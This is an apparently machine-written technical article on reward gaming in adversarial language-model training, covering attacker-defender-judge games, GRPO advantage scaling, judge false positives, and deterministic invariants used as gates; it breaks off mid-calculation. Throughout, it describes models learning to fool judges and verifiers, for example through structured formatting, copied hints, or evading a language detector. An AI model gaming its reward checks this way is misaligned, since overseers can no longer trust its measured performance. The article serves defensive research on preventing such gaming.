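# Deterministic invariants as guards against reward gaming in adversarial training

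## Attackers, judges and rule-based checks

Adversarial training is a way to make a language model more robust by training it against an opponent. An attacker model earns reward for making a defender model fail, and the defender earns reward for withstanding or detecting the attack. A judge decides who won each round. The judge is often a third language model, but it can also be a small classifier, an ordinary program or, in some games, the defender itself. The attacker is also called a generator, sneaky prover, challenger or bug injector, and the defender a detector, critic, verifier or solver.

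The attacker's reward depends on the judge, so if the judge errs, the attacker can be rewarded without having attacked anything. Training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, so what began as a rare accident can become the attacker's main behaviour. One defence is a deterministic invariant, a fixed condition that every valid attack must satisfy and that a program checks before the attacker receives any reward. These checks tend to be crude, often just comparing two strings, but they are appealing because persuasive writing does not affect the result.

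### One round of the game

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a complete version of the loop applied to safety. Each round starts from a seed prompt that is either harmful (develop a program that deletes government files) or only looks similar to a harmful one (develop a program that reads public government files). The attacker rewrites the seed to make the defender more likely to make a mistake. The defender answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the seed. A classifier then makes three yes-or-no judgments: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

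Those calls determine each role's reward. If the answer is harmful, the attacker gains a fixed amount and the defender loses the same amount; if it is harmless, the rewards are reversed. A further term penalizes the defender for refusing a harmless request, since otherwise it could win every round by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a bonus when its rewritten prompt stays in the same class as the seed, which in effect tests whether the attempt is valid. Training then updates the model on both roles' rewards before the next round.

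In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender, under different instructions. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train two separate models, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. Their judge picks the better of two outputs, because language models compare outputs more accurately than they score them individually. They also object to zero-sum rewards. With these rewards, an attacker wins whenever it confuses the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a useful answer to a harmless request nor a good deflection of a harmful one. The attacker then has no reason to look for cleverer attacks.

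Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. In the theorem, an answer is safe if the reward model gives it a score of zero or above, so the guarantee doesn't rule out harmful answers to which the reward model wrongly gives such a score.

### From a reward to an update

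In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a scalar reward, a single number assigned to each output it produces, rather than by copying correct outputs. Training raises the probability of outputs that scored well and lowers the probability of those that scored badly. The reward doesn't record why an output scored well, so an output that earned a 1 through an oversight in the scoring counts as much as one that earned it by doing the task correctly.

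A common method for turning rewards into updates is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) later applied at larger scale. For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ outputs, and each output $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. Its *advantage* is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

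The update makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning it scored above its group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in that case. The full GRPO objective also limits the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference model, but the advantage determines which outputs the update favours.

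The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces large advantages on prompts where nearly all outputs succeed or nearly all fail, because the standard deviation is small there. If rewards are only 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group earns 1, each of those outputs has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is 1 when half the group succeeds, about 3.9 when one of 16 outputs succeeds (the group size in DeepSeek-R1), and about 7.9 when one of 64 does (the group size in DeepSeekMath). Such a large advantage is useful if the model has just solved a hard problem, but harmful if the judge has rewarded a bad output by mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including errors.

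Not all adversarial setups use GRPO. Liu and colleagues train with a related method, Re++, which also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. They do this normalization separately for attacker and defender because the two roles receive opposite rewards.

### Reward gaming and the judge's errors

Reward gaming, often called reward hacking, means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers meant to encourage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an example in which a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters both solved school mathematics problems and judged the solutions, without access to the right answers. In three of five training runs, the share of solutions that passed the judge rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share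 that matched the true answer did not measurably change. The judge approved 54% of wrong answers before training and 75 to 82% after those three runs.

An approval of that sort is a *false positive*: an output that a judge or check accepts although it is not valid. A *false negative* is a valid output that the judge or check rejects. Gupta and Joshi write $r^*$ for the reward that the designer intends and $\tilde r$ for the reward that the checker gives, both 0 or 1, and define the two error rates as

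$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1).$$

If errors are random, the expected reward of a valid output exceeds that of an invalid one by $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. The learning signal shrinks by that factor but still favors valid outputs as long as $J$ is above zero. Models can learn even when many rewards are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a model trained with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed when the trainers flipped 30%.

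Errors that depend on some feature of the output are far more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce the feature. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted answers with the word "python" in them. True accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a clean checker.

Rule-based checkers and language-model judges tend to make different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi report that, on the same mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker had a false-negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language-model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based judges are more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but easier to game once a model trains against them. Because of this risk of gaming, DeepSeek-R1 was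 trained on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards instead of neural reward models. One such rule compared a final answer in a prescribed format with the known solution.

A false positive in ordinary mathematics training is a wrong answer that earns reward, but in adversarial training an attacker's task may be to give a wrong answer, in which case it is a right answer that earns reward.

### A wrong capital of France

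Suppose an attacker must give a wrong answer to the question "What is the capital of France?" and earns a reward of 1 if the defender finds no error and 0 if it does. The attacker samples four answers: Lyon, Marseille, Nice and Paris. The defender flags the first three but finds no error in Paris, which is correct. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Paris therefore gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, so the update makes the attacker more likely to give the correct answer.

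The fault is in the scoring, which counts "no error found" as "error well hidden". The defender judged the geography correctly, and training it more would not help, since a perfect defender would also accept Paris.

A stored reference answer helps. A program compares each of the attacker's answers with the reference, "Paris", and voids the attempt if they match. Paris then earns 0 like the others, so all four advantages are zero and the group leaves the attacker unchanged. The attacker is no longer trained to give the correct answer, though it still hasn't learned to lie well.

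The invariant here is that the answer differs from the reference. Write $C(x,y) = 1$ if output $y$ passes the check on task $x$, and 0 if it fails. The check expresses an invariant if *every* valid output passes it. Passing is then necessary for a valid attack, but an answer that passes may still be worthless. If the reference is "Paris", both "banana" and an empty string pass. An invariant should therefore be used to remove reward but not to grant it.

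For that reason designers usually place it as a *gate*, a check that an output must pass before the judge's score counts at all. In the simplest form the reward is a product,

$$r = C(x,y)\cdot s(x,y),$$

where $s$ is the judge's score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, states the order of authority in words: a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, never the reverse. Wahi's systems rewrite prompts automatically instead of training weights, but the failure that he opens with would be familiar to anyone who trains attackers. An optimizer was supposed to improve the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then returned prose without any ratings, the surrounding software filled in a default of 3 everywhere, and the average error against human ratings *fell*, from 0.96 to 0.92.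 The selection step kept the gutted instructions. A check that the output contains ratings at all would have thrown them out.

### Deterministic, rule-based and correct

People who praise rule-based checks often treat three separate properties as one. A check is *deterministic* if it always gives the same verdict on the same output. It is *rule-based* if someone wrote down the condition it tests. It is *correct* if its verdicts are right.

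A frozen neural classifier can be deterministic without being rule-based. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator of false claims against a detector, and one of its checks is a fixed neural network that picks out names of people, places and other entities. The network should mark the same names each time it runs on the same text, but its criterion is encoded in learned weights that nobody can read as a rule, and it can miss a name for reasons that nobody foresaw.

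A rule-based check can be deterministic and still be wrong. Searching the attacker's text for "Paris" voids "The capital is Lyon, not Paris", which is a valid wrong answer, and lets through "the City of Light", which is a correct one. Widely used software makes similar errors. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers for mathematical answers. One accepted no off-by-one errors when the reference answer was below 10,000 and all of them from 10,000 upwards, because its tolerance of one part in ten thousand treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000. Other checkers accepted an expression but rejected it when a full stop was added.

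These faults have the opposite effect in adversarial training. When a checker fails to recognise "Paris." as "Paris", an ordinary student model loses a reward it deserved. If a guard that voids answers matching the reference makes the same mistake, an attacker can give the true answer, add a full stop and keep a reward it did not deserve. Conversely, a tolerance loose enough to reward a wrong 10,001 in ordinary training would void a legitimate wrong answer from an attacker. Rule-based checkers are known for avoiding false positives because they are strict, but that strictness does not necessarily prevent undeserved rewards when they are used as guards.

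Determinism also has a drawback, because a model can learn to exploit a consistent error in a check more easily than an occasional one. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the model did not exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time. *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit for models that use tools, randomly selects the wording of its judge's instructions on each call so that the model in training cannot adapt to one fixed prompt. Determinism does let engineers reproduce a bad verdict and fix it.

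### Another sense of "invariant", and other names

"Invariant" has a second meaning in this literature: a verdict that stays the same when somebody rewords or relabels the problem. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. A proper answer reads "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the labels: train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound. A checker that tests only whether the labels are correct accepts both answers. So the researchers renamed the trains, left the colours alone, and checked the same answer again. The rule about red cars still holds when train0 becomes t1, but the list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist. When they trained one copy of a model against each kind of checker, the copy trained with the label checker gradually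 started listing labels, while the copy trained with the renaming checker did not.

A condition can be an invariant in both senses. Every genuine rule satisfies the condition "the answer survives renaming", and a program can test it, so it can serve as an invariant of the Paris kind. Xin's audit applies the same idea to the checkers themselves by rewriting a correct answer in equivalent forms and counting how often the verdict changes.

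"Deterministic invariant" is not a settled term. Yang and colleagues write of reward gating, and others of validity checks or consistency validation. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) has an "integrity audit", which runs before scoring and rejects a program if it narrows the problem it was meant to solve or tells the proof checker to accept a step without proof. In one case the specification was impossible to satisfy, the model closed the gap with an unchecked assumption, and the proof checker reported complete success. The audit turned a full bonus into a penalty. *AgentTune* uses what it calls a hard guard, which caps the reward without cancelling it. If an answer shares no vocabulary with the documents it should rest on, the judge's score cannot exceed 0.2. Some authors use the word "oracle" for a source of verdicts that are always right. Gupta and Joshi apply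 it to the trusted reward against which researchers compare a faulty checker, and they warn that an ordinary checker is not an oracle. Wahi gives the same warning about language-model judges.

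## How an attacker exploits an imperfect judge

A judge's accuracy is an average over the outputs it was tested on, but training shifts the attacker's outputs towards whatever the judge accepts. A judge that was right more than 90% of the time at the start of training can therefore be wrong most of the time by the end, even though the judge itself hasn't changed.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker writes prompts that should make a defender fail, and an honest attempt works 20% of the time. The attacker cannot tell in advance which attempts will work, since that depends on what the defender happens to answer. The judge accepts 90% of the real successes and 5% of the failures, so an honest attempt earns on average

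$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22.$$

Suppose also that 1% of the attacker's outputs are invalid in one particular way, such as stating the truth when the task asked for a falsehood, and that the judge accepts 60% of these. At first this hardly matters, because the judge classifies 93% of all outputs correctly and outputs of this kind make up less than 3% of those it accepts.

Many training methods maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. This objective has an exact optimum, in which each output's probability is proportional to its starting probability times an exponential of its expected reward:

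$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of an invalid output against an honest one grow by a factor of $e^{(0.60-0.22)/0.05} = e^{7.6}$, or about 2,000, from 1:99 to about 20:1.

| | At the start | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid kind, share of outputs | 1% | 95% |
| Average reward | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Genuine successes, share of outputs | 20% | 1% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 93% | 43% |

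An engineer who watched only the reward would conclude that the attacks had improved. Published attack success rates have the same weakness. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, points out that almost every paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) reports a success rate from an automated judge rather than a person.

The 95% figure depends on $\beta$ and on the reward for honest attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$ the share of invalid attempts reaches 31%, and with $\beta = 0.2$ only 6%, though a penalty that strong also holds back genuine learning. The reward for honest attempts matters even more. If the attacker could learn which honest attempts succeed, it would make those almost exclusively, because each would get a reward of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the exploit. The exploit dominates because no honest option within the attacker's reach is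 rewarded as highly. Adversarial training tends to make this worse, since the defender is learning too. If a better defender cuts honest success to 5%, the average reward for an honest attempt is about 0.09, while the exploit's is still 0.60, and the exploit's share at the optimum rises above 99%.

A gate is a program that recognises the invalid kind of output and sets its reward to zero. With the same judge and $\beta$, adding the gate reduces that kind from one in 100 outputs to about one in 8,000.

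### Wrong labels for the defender

The judge's mistakes also corrupt the defender's training, because the defender learns from the attacker's outputs. In a game where the attacker plants errors and the defender learns to find them, every attack the judge accepts becomes a training example of an error. If the judge accepts "Paris is the capital of France" as a planted error, the defender is trained to flag a true statement as false. The exploit may then stop earning reward, but only because the defender has learned the wrong answer.

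Games without explicit labels have a similar problem. When the attacker and defender have opposite rewards, a judge that wrongly classifies a harmless answer as harmful lowers the defender's reward for that answer.

In the worked example, 80% of the attacks the judge accepts are genuine at the start, but only about 1.5% are genuine at the optimum. A defender trained on the later batch as "successful attacks" would learn almost entirely from the judge's mistakes.

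The harm from wrong labels is better understood in ordinary mathematics training than in training defenders. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were, although 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels turned out to be right. Only rechecking the labels helped. A formula that corrects training for a known error rate did not, even with the true rate. An attacker's false labels are more like these than like random typing errors, because they cluster in the kinds of cases the judge gets wrong.

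### Answers that look right

The example assumes that an exploit exists and that the attacker can reach it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou shows how readily this happens when the judge has no reference answer. The main experiment had the same design as the Gemma runs described earlier, in which a model judges its own answers to school mathematics problems. It used a 4-billion-parameter model from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The model wrote four answers to each training question, and a program paired one the judge had accepted with one it had rejected. Direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs, then made the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhou switched off the model's step-by-step thinking, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers for the judge to reward by mistake.

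Zhou used a *hidden anchor* to measure what the judge missed. The anchor is a program that checks whether each final answer exactly matches a stored solution. Its result never enters a prompt or a reward, so neither the model nor the judge can adapt to it. If the judge's pass rate rises and the anchor's does not, the judge's pass rate overstates the model's improvement.

On all 1,319 test questions, two rounds of training raised the judge's pass rate from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%. For a model with accuracy $a$, the gap between the two is

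$$(1-a)\,\rho^+ - a\,\rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. It can never exceed $1-a$, the share of answers that are wrong. With step-by-step thinking switched on, accuracy was between 76% and 88% and the gap shrank to roughly 9 to 13 points. A model that is usually right has few wrong answers to pass off.

The wrong answers that got through were tidy, a little shorter than before, and contained arithmetic errors. They also fooled judges that had not been used in training. A judge from Google's Gemma family accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 92% after. Zhou then required three judges from different families to agree, but this panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs. When the panel was used as the training reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, because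 the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. Judges that all respond to plausibility will tend to make the same mistakes.

In a control run, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the stored solution and kept the rest of the training the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap did not change, which shows that the original reward was at fault.

When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer. Its own answer serves as a reference, so the comparison is nearly mechanical. This requires a judge that can solve the problem. The 4-billion-parameter judge solved 93% of these problems, but on programming tasks a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did worse when it had to write its answer first.

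Giving a language model judge the correct answer doesn't fully prevent it from being exploited. Su (2026) discovered this by accident in *When the Judge Gets Played*. In one of 16 training runs, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the model's answers to factual questions right, although it had been given the correct answers and only 6.7% of the model's answers contained them. The model had learned a heavily structured layout. Reformatting other models' answers in a similar way, without changing their content, raised their scores by 7 to 13 points. The judge was also consistent, giving at least 95% of the answers the same grade in all five repeated gradings. A program that searched for the correct answer exposed the discrepancy. After Su switched to a much shorter judging prompt, the problem did not come back.

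Where no exact answer exists, researchers usually audit with a stronger judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against judges that do not reason before scoring earn increasing reward from those judges, while a stronger judge scores them lower. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) train against one judge and evaluate with a panel of three others. Gupta and Joshi report that, with a weak judge on medical questions, the undeserved share of newly credited points grew from 39% to 65%, while a strong judge showed no such trend. Given Zhou's results, however, a panel of models seems a weaker audit than an exact match, because its members may share the blind spot.

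### Which loophole training finds

A judge may have a dozen weaknesses, and a model in training usually settles on one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which one comes first. A pattern of output can spread only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates and call the result *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR},$$

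where $N$ is the number of outputs per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of outputs that show the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. In the worked example, with 256 outputs per step, the invalid kind has an exposure of $256 \times 0.01 \times 0.6$, or about 1.5 wrongly rewarded outputs per step.

To test this, the researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a judge as its only source of reward. They tracked 14 known families of output that contain no solution, ranging from stray symbols to bare assertions of correctness. Without intervention, the model produced these in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, so before reinforcement learning the researchers planted each family in the fine-tuning data at a dose of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated the doses so that each family got each dose in turn, and recorded the exposure scores before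 training.

The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first family to take off was the one with the highest exposure. The family that the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the family that the model produced most often in only two. No family with an exposure below 1.92 took off within the 300 steps of a run, and the worked example would be just below that value. This is consistent with the 95% in the example, because the formula for the optimum gives the end point of training, while exposure indicates how soon a model starts moving towards it.

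A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge graded ordinary answers better but also accepted empty ones more often. Very low accuracy is still a bad sign. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse, while those with 92% or more improved it.

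Every exploit appeared on hard problems, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight tries. Much of the difference between hard and easy problems comes from the large advantages that GRPO gives to rare successes. Vulnerable judges at first accepted about a fifth of the outputs on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit on a hard problem got about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. An attacker facing a good defender is always in a similar position to a model on hard problems, because most of its honest attempts fail. Each mistaken acceptance therefore gets a larger advantage as the defender improves.

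Lyu and colleagues also repeated four runs with a fixed rule that rejected one of the patterns. When the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, the same exploit won as before. When it blocked the winning pattern, another took its place, and the first exploitation came only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure correctly predicted the new winner in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but accepted 26% of the model's outputs anyway, so using the pattern barely improved the model's chance of acceptance.

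These results are evidence against fixing a judge by blocking exploits one by one. A rule derived from the definition of a valid attack, such as "the answer must differ from the reference", blocks every exploit that violates it, including ones nobody has seen. But the evidence is limited to one small model, 14 patterns the researchers already knew, and habits they planted. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the data, and exposure again identified the first exploit every time.

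### Why the training record is not enough

Zhou and Su could tell that something was wrong because they had the correct answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that some information of that sort is necessary. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic check called the verifier decides the reward.

Let $p$ be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct output, which the proofs assume, correct outputs make up $p(1-q)$ of the total. The reward is just $p$ and takes no account of $q$. Correctness changes over time at the rate

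$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q,$$

where a dot means rate of change. The first term is the gain from higher acceptance. The second is the loss as wrong outputs displace correct ones among those that the verifier accepts. Whenever the second is larger, reward rises while correctness falls. If $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9 while $q$ goes from 0.2 to 0.6, for instance, reward nearly doubles and correctness slips from 0.40 to 0.36.

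Two things affect how $q$, the share of accepted errors, changes during training. The first is its current size. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so other things being equal a larger share grows faster. The second is what accepted errors have in common with correct outputs. Learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones may also make accepted errors more likely, or it may make them less likely, in which case $q$ can shrink on its own.

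The impossibility proof compares two worlds with the same verifier. In one, everything the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other some of it is wrong. The verdicts are identical, so the prompts, outputs, rewards and updates follow the same distribution in both. An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off equally often in the two worlds, however detailed the log is. For the same reason, no correction that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct outputs. The proof doesn't apply to a person who reads the outputs and knows the subject, because that person has information from outside the record. Su became suspicious after seeing a sudden jump in a curve, but only a comparison with the stored answers confirmed the suspicion.

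The accompanying experiment was small and deliberately designed to make cheating easy. A model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of them were correct.

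This verifier is deterministic and tests a true invariant, since every correct answer has the right last two digits. It failed because it used the invariant to *grant* reward.

Moya and colleagues then added audits that showed whether an accepted answer was correct. They used the results to push the model away from audited errors, in a direction chosen to leave overall acceptance unchanged. Correctness on test prompts reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. Their formal guarantee requires audits that cover all the errors the model makes, which the experiment did not have. In adversarial training, comparing every attack with a stored reference answer takes almost no compute and fully covers one type of error, outputs that match the truth.

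### The dispute over noisy rewards

Other researchers find that training works well despite a faulty reward. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems, each with three unit tests (small programs that check the code's behaviour), and deliberately corrupted the test results. In the main experiment, each corruption reversed every test result for the whole group of outputs sampled for a prompt. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score on validation problems stayed within one point of the 89% achieved without corruption. At 30% it was two points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The uncertainty range at 20% extends from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the researchers do not claim a general threshold.

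This tolerance arises because reversing 20% of groups shrinks the average advantage without changing its sign. Reversing a whole group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$, so if that happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)A$, or $0.6A$ at 20%. Reversing individual outputs does more harm. Doing so for 10% of them lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%.

In these experiments, however, the corruption was resampled each time the model saw a problem, so no type of output could benefit from it for long. Plesner and colleagues note that they did not model persistent blind spots. When they used a language model to predict the test results instead, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each score comes from a single run, and the two judges differ in both how often they err and the kinds of errors they make.

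If the judge in the worked example instead accepted every kind of invalid output 20% of the time, and still accepted 90% of real successes, it would be wrong about 18% of the initial outputs, nearly three times as many as before. Yet an honest attempt would earn 0.34 on average and the exploit only 0.20, so the exploit would shrink from 1% of outputs to 0.06%. This second judge is safer despite being less accurate, because the attacker cannot exploit it. The index $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ nevertheless ranks it below the original judge, at 0.70 against 0.84. Even after the exploit has taken over, $J$ for the original judge is still 0.32, well above zero.

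In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by the checker on the same arithmetic task. Moderate random errors and even extreme systematic false negatives delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to reply in Chinese and another learned to trick the language detector, and both kept improving at arithmetic.

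When the checker produced systematic false positives by accepting near misses, almost every output earned reward by about step 50 and learning stalled. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer caused fewer errors at the start but did more damage, because it pushed the model towards consistently high or low answers. A checker that rewarded a polite opening word also led to a plateau. Another that rewarded a word associated with programming caused the collapse that Gupta and Joshi cite, because the model drifted into writing code with made-up results.

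Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by whether outputs with the rewarded feature are, on average, better or worse than the rest by the true standard. Common features associated with worse outputs led to collapse, while features associated with better outputs usually led to a plateau. Rare features associated with worse outputs tended to disappear. That is the best argument against alarm, and it seems at odds with an exploit that grows from 1% to 95%. But their models could earn full reward honestly, and with a clean checker they solved about 90% of the problems. The attacker in the example earns 0.22 for honest work. Correct answers can outcompete a rare exploit until it disappears, but they provide much less competition when most honest attempts fail.

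Systematic errors can also be harmless if the model has no way to find them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of Python problems in which weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on other problems. The false positives did not increase over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that one camp has mostly studied random flips and the other wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes. Random errors can also do harm. In one set of experiments with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, they reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, though part of that loss may come from the training setup.

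An attacker's task is to search for outputs that get a favourable verdict, so results on judges that make random errors offer little reassurance. Occasional accurate checks may not be enough either. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth step, training that would have stalled mostly recovered, but training that would have collapsed still did, only a little more slowly. Preventing the collapse took a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the feature that fooled the faulty checker, now alongside correct answers.

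## A hallucination generator trained against a detector

In the capital of France example, the attacker earned reward for a correct answer because the scoring never checked that the answer was wrong. Yang and colleagues ran into the same fault when they trained their system, Hallucination Self-Play, and they describe both the gaming they saw and the checks they added. The system trains a model to detect hallucinations, which here means claims that a source document contradicts or fails to support. Detectors need many examples and human annotation is expensive, so other researchers have had language models write false claims. But a generator that never changes keeps making the same kinds of errors, and the detector soon learns them all. Yang and colleagues therefore also train the generator, which acts as the attacker, and reward it for claims that give the current detector trouble. The detector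 acts as both defender and judge.

### Two roles from one model

The generator receives a question, some passages that contain the answer, and instructions to write a confident, plausible answer that contradicts the passages or adds something they don't support. The instructions don't specify a type of error, because the researchers wanted varied errors to emerge from self-play. The generator gets no training beforehand.

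The detector reads the passages and an answer, then lists the exact stretches of text (spans) it labels as hallucinated. An empty list means it labels the answer faithful. An answer is faithful only if the passages fully support it, so a true statement that the passages don't mention still counts as a hallucination.

The generator and detector start from the same base model, either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Unlike the generator, the detector first learns by copying correct outputs. Its training uses *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 language model answers in which people marked the hallucinated words. One version of the detector lists the hallucinated spans directly, and another writes out its reasoning first. *RAGTruth* contains no reasoning to copy, so the researchers sampled several attempts per example from the base model and kept those that found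 every marked span. An attempt that marked the entire answer would pass this filter, but the detector didn't learn to do this. At this stage it still missed about 41% of the hallucinated answers in the test set, and about 80% of its flags were correct.

Training then alternates between the generator and detector roles. While the detector is frozen, the generator learns through GRPO on questions from *HotpotQA* (2018). Each question in this dataset has a stored reference answer and usually requires facts from more than one passage. The generator writes eight answers per question, and the detector judges each answer ten times, so a stage of 10,000 samples takes about 800,000 detector judgments.

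Next, the researchers freeze the generator and have it write answers for the detector to learn from, using the generator's reward function to select the useful ones. To balance these, they add faithful answers, which the base model writes under instructions to stick to the passages and which they filter against the reference answers. The reference answers are much shorter than what a model would normally write, so the researchers don't use them as faithful examples. The detector gets a reward of 1 for a correct yes-or-no verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The reward doesn't depend on the spans at this stage, because a small generator can't reliably mark its own errors.

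Every selected answer from the generator is added to the detector's training data with the label "hallucinated". If the reward function accepts a faithful answer by mistake, the detector therefore trains on a mislabeled example.

### Hard but detectable

Let $\hat r$ be the share of the ten detector runs that flag an answer. The runs can differ because the researchers sample them at temperature 1.0, a setting that makes outputs vary. The generator's initial reward, which Yang and colleagues call the detector-guided reward, is

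$$r_{\text{det}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r = 0,\\ 1-\hat r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If one of the ten runs flags an answer, the reward is 0.9, and if six do, it is 0.4. The reward is zero if all ten runs flag the answer or if none do.

The formula comes from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which a model sets programming tasks for itself. It is meant to find tasks at the edge of the learner's ability. The detector learns nothing from GRPO training on an error that it always or never catches. If it catches an error two times in ten, training can make those correct attempts more likely.

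Giving zero reward to answers that no detector run flags also provides some protection against truth-matching outputs. In the capital of France game, "Paris" would have earned full reward even against a perfect defender. Here, a perfect detector would never flag a faithful answer, so it would earn 0. But an imperfect detector raises false alarms, and a single one raises the reward from 0 to 0.9.

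The size of this problem is easy to calculate. If each run independently flags an answer with probability $q$, the answer earns on average

$$(1-q) - (1-q)^{10}.$$

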